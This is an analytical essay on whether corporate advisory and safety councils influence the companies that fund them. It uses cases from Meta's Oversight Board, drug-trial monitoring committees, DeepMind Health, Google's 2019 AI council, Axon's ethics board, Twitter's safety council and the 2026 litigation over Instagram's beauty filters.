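If the Oversight Board were protecting its funding, it might overturn Meta's decisions less often in the months before that funding came up for renewal. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* labels decisions "upheld" or "overturned", so anyone could count them, but the result would be hard to interpret.

The Board chooses its own cases, so it could go easier on Meta by selecting cases where Meta was right, without changing how it judges any of them. A comparison of overturn rates would have to leave out summary decisions, because Meta has already reversed itself before the Board issues one. The sample would also be small, since the Board issued only 34 full decisions in 2024. Suppose it overturned Meta in 75% of such cases in a year far from a renewal and in 60% in the year before one. With 34 decisions in each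 year, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

The timing of the Board's public criticism provides some evidence. In May 2022, Meta withdrew a request for advice on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, which the Board called "disappointing". Axios reported that Meta committed the $150 million two months later. In March 2026, while its funding was in doubt, the Board warned against expanding Community Notes worldwide. In October, with its funding secure through 2028, it criticised Meta for removing the No Kings account, an error that Meta blamed on technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

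The Board has criticised Meta both before and after renewals. These few examples can't rule out a subtler effect, which may not show up in verdicts on posts. Meta loses almost nothing when the Board restores a post, so it has little reason to punish the Board for it. If money influences the Board, it is more likely to affect which subjects the Board chooses. The Board's silence about Meta's income from scam advertisements would fit that explanation, but its narrow mandate and habit of waiting for cases could also explain the silence.

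### Grants to the organisations on safety councils

Safety councils raise a different problem, because companies often fund the organisations whose leaders advise them. ConnectSafely, a founding member of Facebook's 2009 board, lists Meta and Google among its supporters. Its co-founder, Larry Magid, disclosed Facebook's support in his newspaper columns while ConnectSafely was advising the company. The Family Online Safety Institute, another founding member, gets much of its income from the fees of corporate members, which have included Facebook. In 2017 Facebook provided £1 million to train "digital safety ambassadors" in British secondary schools through two charities, including Childnet, which was also on the original board. Common Sense Media, another member of that board, now has its own arrangement with OpenAI.

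The organisations are mostly open about this support, which is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but readers can't tell from the disclosure what a charity would have said without the grant. The money may still do a lot of good, since a charity that trains pupils in every secondary school probably protects more children than one that only writes critical reports.

A grant's share of the charity's income matters more than its size. If Facebook provides 5% of the budget, the director can afford to lose it. If it provides 40%, she has to consider the staff she would dismiss without it, which can affect what she says even if Facebook never threatens her. A charity with several technology companies as donors depends less on each of them, but may become reluctant to support laws that all of them oppose.

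The protest by Meta's safety council in January 2025 is good evidence that such grants don't always keep recipients quiet, although it came only after Meta had made its decision. A stronger test would compare how funded and unfunded groups respond to the same policy, preferably before the company decides on it.

### Unpaid councils

Advisers who refuse payment do not depend on a personal fee, but their organisations may still receive grants from the company. Unpaid service also favours people whose employers can spare them, which excludes many of the users and moderators who know most about abuse.

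Spending little on a council also makes it easier to ignore. A company that spends $30 million a year on an oversight body has a reason to use it, if only to justify the expense. If the company pays only for a few plane tickets, it can cancel a meeting without wasting money. It can also close the council cheaply, because there are no salaries to pay off and no trust with money left in it. Meta, by contrast, had already paid for the Oversight Board's next few years when it began to discuss ending its support, so the Board could keep working while the two sides negotiated.

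Advisers also spend more time on the work if they are paid. An unpaid expert might read a short briefing before a call, but few would spend a week on a company's test results. If a company wants advisers to find problems that its own staff have missed, it will usually have to pay them.

Unpaid advisers can leave without losing income, but this advantage is useful only if they are free to explain why they left.

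### How drug companies pay people to stop their trials

A large drug trial often has a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who check the results while the trial is running. The company testing the drug, called the sponsor, usually pays them. Formally, the committee only gives advice, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. The committee is therefore an advisory council in the sense used here, but it is much more effective than any of the social media councils.

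The sponsor and the committee's members agree on a charter before they see any results. It sets out who can serve, when they will meet, which data they will receive and what results should lead them to recommend stopping. The members therefore don't have to argue about how many deaths are too many after the deaths have occurred, when the sponsor may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

The stopping rules must also prevent false alarms. If a committee tests a useless drug's results five times during a trial, each time accepting the usual 5% chance of error, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect at least once. Charters therefore usually require stronger evidence at early checks. Committees tend to stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and they can use their judgement when something unexpected happens.

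The members then get information that the sponsor doesn't have. Patients and their doctors don't know who is taking the drug and who is in the comparison group, and the sponsor's managers normally don't either. A separate statistician prepares unblinded results comparing the two groups and gives them only to the committee. Members of a social media council, by contrast, see only what the company shows them.

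Finally, a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration, can halt a trial, and a sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the study within five working days. The sponsor also has to submit its data to get the drug approved, so the regulator would very likely find out if it ignored a warning about deaths. The families of dead patients could then sue. In the first section's model, both the chance of discovery (*p*) and the resulting loss (*h*) are very high.

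Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib illustrates this. The drug raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer hoped it would replace the income from Lipitor, its best-selling medicine. The trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took Lipitor's active ingredient, and half also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important drugs of its generation.

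Two days later, the monitoring committee recommended stopping. Eighty-two patients had died in the torcetrapib group, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Pfizer ended the trial the same day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million. Its shares fell more than 10% on the next trading day.

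The Pfizer case passes the four tests much more clearly than anything the safety councils have done, even though Pfizer paid the committee's members throughout. The advice came before the decision, and the company followed it and gave up an enormous amount of money. Other causes don't explain the timing, because Pfizer was still promoting the drug that week.

Monitoring committees can also fail. In 1999 Merck was comparing its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. By December, 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen. The committee let the trial continue. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair and his wife had owned about $73,000 of Merck stock. The members had a scientific reason to hesitate to stop the trial, since naproxen might have been protecting patients' hearts, and the trial was due to end within months. Merck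 withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger.

A drug company's adviser earns the same fee for attending meetings whether a drug succeeds or fails, but any shares the adviser holds in the company are worth more if the drug succeeds. Similarly, paying a technology company's adviser a fixed fee for a fixed term is fairly harmless, but stock, a contract the company can end at will, or a grant due for renewal gives the adviser something to lose by objecting.

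Funding explains how long an advisory body lasts, how much work it can do and perhaps which subjects it avoids. It doesn't explain why Meta could change its content rules in 2025 without asking its safety council, or why the Oversight Board can't issue a binding ruling on how the feed ranks posts. An endowment of $750 million would secure the Board's future but wouldn't give it authority over any more decisions.

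## What happens when advisers resign or a council is closed

An adviser who loses an argument with a company can keep arguing or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is mainly about the customers and members of failing organisations. A parent unhappy with a school, for example, can complain to the head teacher (voice) or move her child elsewhere (exit).

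Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But he also noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first. When they leave a school, for example, it loses the critics who would have complained the loudest, and it may get worse.

An adviser brings in no revenue, unlike a parent paying private school fees, so she can hurt the company by leaving only if her resignation damages its reputation. Her threat to leave therefore works only if people would hear about it and the company would suffer as a result. In the first section's model, a resignation with a public explanation raises *p*, the chance of discovery, to nearly 1. The loss, *h*, depends on how many members leave and on whether the company's customers, staff or regulators care. A member who leaves quietly to "focus on other commitments" changes neither *p* nor *h*.

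Advisers can carry out a threat to resign only once, so their influence should be greatest just before they leave.

A company can leave too, by closing the council. This happened in three of the four cases below.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018

DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, started a health division in February 2016 and appointed nine unpaid outside reviewers to scrutinise it. The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggested kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable patient records to test the app. Wagner later used this transfer as his example of ethics washing.

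DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had better terms than almost any other corporate advisers. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote that the company needed people "to yell at us". According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), the reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements, could speak freely to the press and set their own agenda. They had £50,000 a year to spend on staff and outside experts of their choice, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

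The reviewers used this freedom to hire a security firm, which inspected the data centre and the app and found 11 weaknesses, none of them serious. They also hired a lawyer, who read the unredacted contracts and concluded that DeepMind had only processed the records on behalf of the Royal Free hospital, so the hospital was responsible for any breach of data protection law. The day before the panel published its first report, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken that law.

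In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health answered all of the reviewers' recommendations. The company promised to publish all its future contracts with the National Health Service (NHS), with few redactions. This was a fairly small concession, because the company had already published its contracts with three hospital trusts.

The reviewers probably had more effect on how DeepMind dealt with patients. In 2017 they criticised it for doing too little about public fears that Google would get the data. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called public engagement the area that had changed most, based partly on evidence from an outside expert it had commissioned. DeepMind might have improved anyway, because it had started working with a patient advocate before the first report, but it did spend money on the problem after the reviewers identified it.

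In the second report, the reviewers also asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises if its managers left or if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it to break them. They recommended finding a way to make the promises last even where they were not legally binding. Replying for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) said that hospitals controlled their data under binding contracts and promised to make those contracts clearer, but offered nothing to protect the promises that were not in a contract.

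On 13 November 2018, five months after its health review panel's second report, DeepMind announced that it was transferring its health division to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. DeepMind said, in Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, that the panel concentrated on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. The panel's UK focus is a reason to add foreign reviewers, but it doesn't explain why British patients no longer needed the British ones. DeepMind had recently appointed three new reviewers and agreed to terms of up to three years.

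Julian Huppert, who had chaired the panel until that summer, did not protest. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quotes him as confident that Google would handle the data well because the hospitals still controlled it. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University who had long criticised the project, said that DeepMind's promise never to connect the data with Google was meaningless without a contract to back it. They could both have been right, since the contracts protected the records but not the arrangements for outside scrutiny. Medical Device Network reported that Google had not announced plans to create a similar panel or publish its NHS contracts.

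Google shut down Streams in 2021. According to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, nearly every NHS trust had stopped using it by then.

The reviewers had ample opportunity to raise concerns, and they influenced the managers who had invited them. But those managers did not make the decision to move the division to Google, and a threat to resign would have had little effect on an owner that was about to close the panel anyway.

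### Google's council of 2019

Four months later, Google announced its own Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. According to TIME, Google named eight members on 26 March 2019 and asked them to advise on subjects such as face recognition and biased algorithms. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that they were to meet four times that year and might also discuss military uses of AI.

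Google seems to have planned to consult the council on something important. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of the eight members, recalled in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council was to spend its whole first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition. The social media councils rarely got to examine a draft policy with so much money at stake.

The meeting never took place. Within a week Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, withdrew because he did not think the council was the "right forum", Mobile World Live reported. Meanwhile, nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her comments about transgender people, among other things, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. The signatories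 were only about 2.5% of Alphabet's workforce, but they included people Google would have found hard to replace.

On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Google said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

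Staff had petitioned Google to remove only James, one of the council's eight members. Google would have angered conservatives by removing her and prolonged the dispute with staff by keeping her. Closing the council ended the argument, and Google lost almost nothing because the members had not yet done any work it would miss.

Bryson regretted the closure. In KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, she said it made sense to have a range of political views on the council and that she didn't believe the council was just for show. She argued that companies worry about liability and want to be able to prove they tried to build their products properly.

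The staff protest led Google to drop the council, but there is no evidence that it changed a decision about a product. It also kept these outsiders from examining the face recognition policy. A badly chosen panel could have made a bad policy look respectable, as critics of the council might reply, but the council closed before this could be tested.

The staff's influence also had limits. Meredith Whittaker led a research group at Google and had helped organise a staff walkout in 2018. After the council closed, she wrote to colleagues that her role was about to be "changed dramatically". According to the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, she also said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to stay at Google. Google denied retaliating.

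### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Its ethics board first met in April 2018, and a coalition of civil rights groups immediately sent it an open letter. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018) published a copy of the letter, in which the coalition called live face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical". Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon had invited declined to join the board, some because of the confidentiality terms.

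Those who joined Axon's ethics board thought the terms were acceptable. The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) reported that members could not discuss products in development until Axon made them public. If Axon dropped a product before production, members had to keep it confidential. They could earn $15,000 a year, $5,000 of it as a flat fee and the rest for attending two meetings. They wrote that Axon had never refused them information they asked for.

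In the same June 2019 report, the board advised against face recognition on body cameras. It wanted the technology to become far more accurate, and equally accurate across races and genders, before anyone deployed it. It also wanted evidence of benefits, and it wanted each place to decide openly and democratically before its police adopted the technology. It asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces to a database.

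Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, largely agreed with the board's recommendation. In a statement quoted by Complex, he said that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", citing ethical concerns and the limits of the technology.

Axon made its decision after the board gave its advice, and the decision matched the advice, but it is less clear how much the company gave up. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were then working on putting face matching into a product, and civil rights groups had been demanding for over a year that it commit not to do so. Still, Axon publicly gave up a possible future product, so its competitors and critics could see whether it kept its word. None of the social media councils has a similar concession on record.

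Members later credited the board with other changes, including Axon's withdrawal of a software tool that collected data from social media sites. Because the tool already existed, its withdrawal would be stronger evidence of the board's influence, but the claim comes only from the members. They also said that Axon had rejected some of their advice.

### The Taser drone

In spring 2022, the board considered a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, listed the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began writing a public report.

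On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, although the board had pleaded with the company to hold back, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, together with cameras that would stream live video. Smith wrote, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality" (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

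Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the plan would bring sweeping surveillance and had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They also objected that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the original trial, so at least one of the nine had either supported it or not voted. That member presumably objected to the larger plan or to how Axon had announced it, not to all Taser drones.

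Smith defended himself by saying he wanted to start a public discussion. Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor and one of the nine ethics board members who resigned, replied in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon needed at least a couple of years to build anything, so it had time to listen to its board first.

Axon paused the project, but reports disagree about the order of events. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) describes the pause as a response to the resignations, while Al-Sibai reported that Axon pulled the plan first and that this "wasn't enough" for the members. But in the statement Fronteras Desk quotes, Smith already called it "unfortunate" that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he seems to have known they were leaving when he announced the pause.

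If the nine had resigned in May, after their private vote, the confidentiality terms might have prevented them from explaining why, because the drone was still in development. Smith's announcement made the plan public, which freed them to talk about it.

### What Axon did next

Axon does not appear to have put a Taser drone on sale since then, but it bought a military drone maker in 2023, Reilly reported in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* for The Markup. Reilly also wrote that Smith's vision for the armed drones included a fictional story in which one prevents a shooting at a daycare centre.

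Axon kept its promise on face recognition for almost six and a half years. Then, in December 2025, up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing Axon cameras that could match faces. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called the force the first in the world to test them. The watch lists contained 7,065 people. Most had police warnings for things like violence or weapons, and 724 had warrants for serious crimes. Officers did not learn of matches during their shifts, because trained staff reviewed them later.

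Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. He said the technology had become much more accurate, and that testing it outside the United States would show what safeguards it needed. The trial doesn't clearly break the 2019 promise, which applied to sales and only "at this time". The board had also left open whether better technology might be acceptable later, but it had set conditions that Axon's trial did not obviously meet.

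| What the board asked for in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, equal across races and genders | Axon reported large improvements, but said that lighting, distance and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin |
| An open, democratic decision before police adopt it | The police sent the province's privacy commissioner their assessment on the day they announced the trial |
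| Evidence of benefits | The trial was partly meant to find out whether the technology works |

The commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval before starting. The police replied that a trial did not require it, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its tests of the technology. When he sat on the board, he could have asked for them. Axon also declined to name the company that supplied the face-matching software. Four months later, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) reported from police records that it was Corsight AI. The records also showed a possible extension of the trial and an outage that the police called a "critical fault". Biometric Update noted that Essex Police in England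 had paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible bias, although the company has passed an independent assessment by the British Standards Institution.

### The end of Twitter's council

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. He soon announced a new "content moderation council" to help with major decisions, then dropped the idea. On 4 November he fired the company's human rights team, according to Amnesty International's *Twitter's Decision to Disband Safety Council Threatens Wellbeing of Users* (2022). Twitter already had a Trust and Safety Council, whose former members wrote that the new management never consulted the full council and kept rescheduling its meetings.

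On 8 December three members publicly resigned, saying that users' safety and wellbeing were declining, "contrary to claims by Elon Musk". One of them was Anne Collier, whose organisation, ConnectSafely, had also been on Facebook's original safety board. The same day, Twitter confirmed that the council would meet the following Monday for an open conversation with Ella Irwin, the company's new head of trust and safety.

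*Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022) reports that Musk responded to the resignations of three council members by spreading the claim that they had failed to act against child sexual exploitation. He called the alleged failure "a crime", and the three received a wave of abuse. Some of the remaining members emailed Twitter to demand that it stop misrepresenting the council, because the false claims were putting members in danger.

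Twitter closed the council by email less than an hour before Monday's meeting. In the message, signed only "Twitter", the company said it was reconsidering how to get outside views and that the council was "not the best structure to do this". Two days later, sixteen former members condemned the closure in a joint statement and called on Twitter to stop making arbitrary moderation decisions.

Neither the resignations nor the statement seems to have changed Twitter's policies. The company kept loosening its rules, and in April 2023 it removed an explicit ban on deliberately misgendering transgender users. The closure came only four days after the resignations, which may have hastened it. But Musk had been ignoring the council for six weeks by then, so it already had little influence.

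In Hirschman's terms, the three members made their exit as public as they could, but they lost more by resigning than Musk did, who lost nothing he valued. He had bought Twitter for $44 billion partly because he disliked how it moderated posts, and a protest from its former moderation advisers may even have helped him with his supporters.

### Resignation or publicity?

The table compares what changed in each case.

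| Case | Who left | What the company changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health | Nobody resigned over it; the company closed the panel | More public engagement and a promise to publish contracts, both before the closure | About a year for the promise, as far as is known |
| Google's council | One member of eight | It closed the council | Permanently |
| Axon, face recognition | Nobody | It promised not to sell face matching on body cameras | Almost six and a half years before the first police trial |
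| Axon, Taser drone | Nine members of 12 or 13 | It paused the project | Apparently more than four years |
| Twitter's council | Three members | It closed the council | Permanently |

The resignation at Axon is the only one of these that came with a product decision in the advisers' favour. Smith went ahead despite the board's private vote and its pleas, but he reversed himself within days of announcing the plan publicly. The arguments against the drone had hardly changed in those days, so the public reaction must explain most of the reversal.

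It is harder to say how much the resignations added to that reaction. Many people would have hated the idea of Taser drones in schools whether or not Axon had an ethics board. The EFF (2022) thanked both the board and the people who had complained on social media, even though one of its own lawyers was among the nine who resigned. But the resignations turned an unpopular announcement into a story about a company that had overruled its own experts. They also left Axon without most of the people it had cited as proof of its good intentions. Axon had more reason than Musk to worry about both effects, because it sells mainly to public agencies, whose spending elected officials often have to approve.

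The proportion of members who resigned probably mattered too. When three quarters of a board resigns, the company can't easily dismiss those who left as a few malcontents. At Twitter, only three people left a council with about 100 member organisations.

Pausing the drone was also an easy concession for Axon. Friedman estimated that it was years from completion, so Axon lost no current sales by pausing it. If the members had resigned over the body camera, Axon would surely have kept selling it.

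### The case for staying

Members who resign give up their access. The nine who left Axon's board acknowledged this, writing that it had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of making, which had let them warn the public and legislators. By the time of the Edmonton trial, Friedman was asking for information through a reporter.

Resignations can also leave a council more sympathetic to the company. At Axon, the remaining members had probably supported the small drone trial, since the eight who opposed it were the most likely to resign. A company can then fill the vacancies with people more beholden to it. Twitch did something similar when it replaced its advisers with streamers it had picked as ambassadors.

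In an invented example, a council member expects the company to make ten decisions during her term, including the current one. If she stays, she has a 10% chance of changing each decision, so she can expect to change one. If she resigns publicly, she has a 60% chance of stopping the current product but loses her influence over the other nine decisions. If all ten are equally important, she should stay, because 0.6 is less than 1. She should resign if the current decision matters at least twice as much as each of the others.

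Her 10% chance depends partly on the company believing she might leave, which weakens this argument. Hirschman described the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. They could always tell themselves that the policy would be worse without them, and this reasoning became more persuasive as the war became more destructive. Their colleagues got used to their objections, and Johnson is said to have greeted one of the dissenters as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

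Advisers can also protest publicly without resigning, if their terms allow it. DeepMind's reviewers could do this at any time, and Meta's safety council did it in January 2025. Neither group persuaded the parent company or its chief executive to change a major decision, but the advisers kept their access while they objected.

It may be better for advisers to decide in advance what would justify resigning, much as drug trial committees agree on their stopping rules before they see any results. Axon's board had partly done this, since its operating principles committed the company to involving the board at the earliest stage of a new product. When Smith announced the drones without doing so, members who disagreed about the technology could still agree that he had broken the terms on which they had joined.

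## How courts, regulators and investors give advice force

Advice that a company rejects in private can cost it money years later, even if no adviser resigns or speaks out. If people sue the company over the harm, the advice helps prove that the company knew about it. The best-documented example is Instagram's decision to allow filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Outside experts warned Meta about the filters in 2019, and jurors heard about the warning in 2026.

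### The advice on cosmetic surgery filters

Some Instagram filters altered users' faces to imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery, such as fuller lips or a narrower nose. Most of the public information about Meta's handling of these filters comes from internal documents that US states obtained and quoted in lawsuits. The states picked the quotations that helped their case, and The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms* notes that Meta disputes their account.

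According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, Meta commissioned a psychologist at Duke University in October 2018 to review the research on edited selfies. The review concluded that the risks, including eating disorders, "far outweigh the benefits". Instagram introduced the selfie filters anyway. When journalists and mental health experts attacked them publicly a year later, Meta temporarily banned them within about a month. Meta already had the psychologist's warning, so the publicity seems to have prompted the ban.

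Staff then had to recommend a permanent policy. Instagram's head of public policy told colleagues that staff had consulted "nearly 20 outside experts and academics", almost all of whom agreed that the filters were harmful. Fortune (2026) reports that the number cited at trial was 18. Meta had consulted these experts about a single decision, so they were not a standing safety council.

In November 2019, Meta staff proposed a permanent ban on effects that beautify a face in ways only surgery could. Andrew Bosworth, who ran the company's virtual and augmented reality work, objected that users would move to apps with fewer restrictions. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, wanted to keep the ban. Mark Zuckerberg was due to discuss the proposal at a meeting on 2 April 2020. Silicon Republic reported from the court documents that he rejected it by email the day before and told staff to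 lift the temporary ban. The meeting never took place.

The states' complaints attribute three reasons to Zuckerberg. He thought the ban "felt paternalistic" and, according to Good Morning America, saw a "clear demand" for the filters. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users off* reports that he also said he had seen "no data" that the filters did harm, although staff had given him a document describing the experts' consensus.

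The last reason has some merit. The Duke review covered edited selfies in general, and a consensus among experts is not data on how Instagram's filters affected users. But Meta was better placed than any academic to collect that data, and it could have kept the ban while it did.

These experts gave their advice before the decision, and they had more support inside the company than most outside advisers can hope for, including from its second most powerful executive. The decision still went against them because Zuckerberg could overrule everyone.

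Meta told Fortune in 2023 that it still banned filters that "directly promote" cosmetic surgery. But filters that only imitated the results remained available that October, according to the complaint Silicon Republic quotes. In January 2025 Meta shut down all filters made by outside developers, PBS reported.

### How advice becomes evidence

Private advice usually reaches a jury in five steps:

1. Staff record the advice in emails, slides or minutes.
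2. A state investigates or an injured user sues, and the company has to hand over relevant documents.
3. The lawyers quote the documents in a public complaint, often with parts blacked out at first.
4. At trial, they use the advice to show what the company knew and when.
5. The company loses, or pays to avoid the risk of losing.

A court can order a company to produce its own emails even if its advisers have signed confidentiality agreements. Companies can usually withhold exchanges in which they seek legal advice, and often the work of experts whom their lawyers hire to prepare for a lawsuit. Ordinary advice about a product has no such protection, so a company that expects its advisers' warnings to stay secret may be underestimating the chance that it will have to produce them in a lawsuit.

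Plaintiffs can use an expert warning to prove different things, depending on the claim. Under Tennessee's consumer protection law, leaving out important information can count as deception. The state argued that Meta knew from its experts that the filters were dangerous and didn't tell parents. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, which is much easier if 18 experts predicted it. A warning can also support punitive damages, which a California jury may award if a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

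But a girl's lawyers still have to prove that a filter injured her. The advice alone doesn't show that, and other troubles in her life may have caused the harm. The same documents can also help a company. If Meta had kept the ban, its lawyers could have shown jurors the consultation as evidence that the company had taken care.

### The 2026 trials and settlement

The first big test was in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as Kaley, sued Meta and Google's YouTube. She had started using Instagram at nine, according to The Jerusalem Post, and said beauty filters had contributed to her distorted view of her body. Her lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about the experts' advice. They also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who said the company was trying to be as safe as possible while censoring as little as possible. *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage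 have their day in court* describes Zuckerberg making a similar argument about balancing harm against free expression.

In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the judge refused to set the verdict aside and that Meta appealed in July. Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

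The state cases involved much more money. In New Mexico, where the state had accused Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge later added $567 million (Gil, 2026, in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). Digital Policy Alert records that in April, Massachusetts' highest court refused to dismiss that state's suit, which also cited the filters.

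In August a Tennessee jury saw emails in which several Meta executives opposed cosmetic beauty filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg, according to Hughes (2026), in *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*. A former executive in charge of "responsible innovation" testified that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns. She also said that Meta's employees generally meant well on safety, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*.

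Eight days later, Meta announced a settlement with more than 50 attorneys general, including Tennessee's, without admitting wrongdoing. Another trial, brought by four states, had just begun in California. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the amount rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion.

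The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the product changes, which needed a court's approval. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and can't use the apps between midnight and 6am unless a parent allows it. Meta must also ban cosmetic procedure filters for these users.

So Meta agreed to part of what the experts had wanted almost seven years earlier. The 2019 proposal would have covered adults as well. By 2026, Meta probably also had little to lose from the ban, since it had already closed its platform to outside developers' filters.

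The experts deserve only a small part of the credit for the rest. The states' cases covered many features besides filters, including notifications and endless feeds, and relied heavily on the work of Meta's own researchers. Hutchinson (2026) also points out in *Meta settles landmark lawsuit for $18B* that a long trial could have revealed more damaging material and that Meta faced over $1 trillion in combined claims.

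The settlement nevertheless limits how long teenagers can use the product, which none of the safety councils is known to have achieved. James Steyer, whose organisation left Facebook's first safety board, said the settlement proved that "the prospect of paying real money works" (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

Even so, the guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Newsday (2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement, which suggests investors had feared worse.

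Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue despite the settlement, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In late October, Meta settled with another teenager during a trial (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)).

### Whether companies will stop asking

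If Meta had never consulted the experts, the states would have had less evidence against it. A company's lawyers might therefore tell managers to ask experts fewer questions, or to take advice by phone and write nothing down.

The best evidence that companies react this way concerns Meta's internal research. In August 2021 Meta learned that The Wall Street Journal was about to publish some of its findings on teenagers. According to the Tennessee complaint, staff then told a researcher to lock down documents on mental wellbeing. By October the communications team was reviewing findings before researchers could share them even with colleagues. Meta restricted the results of a large survey on users' bad experiences to 66 people. One employee worried that it would be "a big problem" if researchers had to "sanitize" findings for the people who needed them.

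Meta was reacting to leaks in that episode, so it doesn't show how the fear of lawsuits affects a company. An October 2025 ruling in Washington, DC, offers more direct evidence. The judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She refused to let Meta withhold those exchanges as confidential legal advice. Meta said that the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

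There is less evidence about outside advice, because questions that companies never ask leave no record. Companies continue to create councils. Snap settled Kaley's claim before the trial and still appointed a slightly larger safety board in November 2026, though this doesn't show what Snap will ask the board.

Lawmakers have dealt with this problem before. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. Most US states also protect the discussions in which hospital doctors review each other's mistakes. Similar protection for safety councils might make companies more willing to consult them, but it would also have kept the filter emails from the jury. Such protection seems unwise unless companies must publish something in return, such as a summary of the advice and how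 the company responded.

Taking advice orally also has drawbacks for the company. Colleagues who missed the call won't know about the danger, and the company can't later prove that it took care. Advisers have reason to put their advice in writing. A dated letter is harder to ignore than a remark in a meeting, because its recipients know that a lawyer may one day read it aloud.

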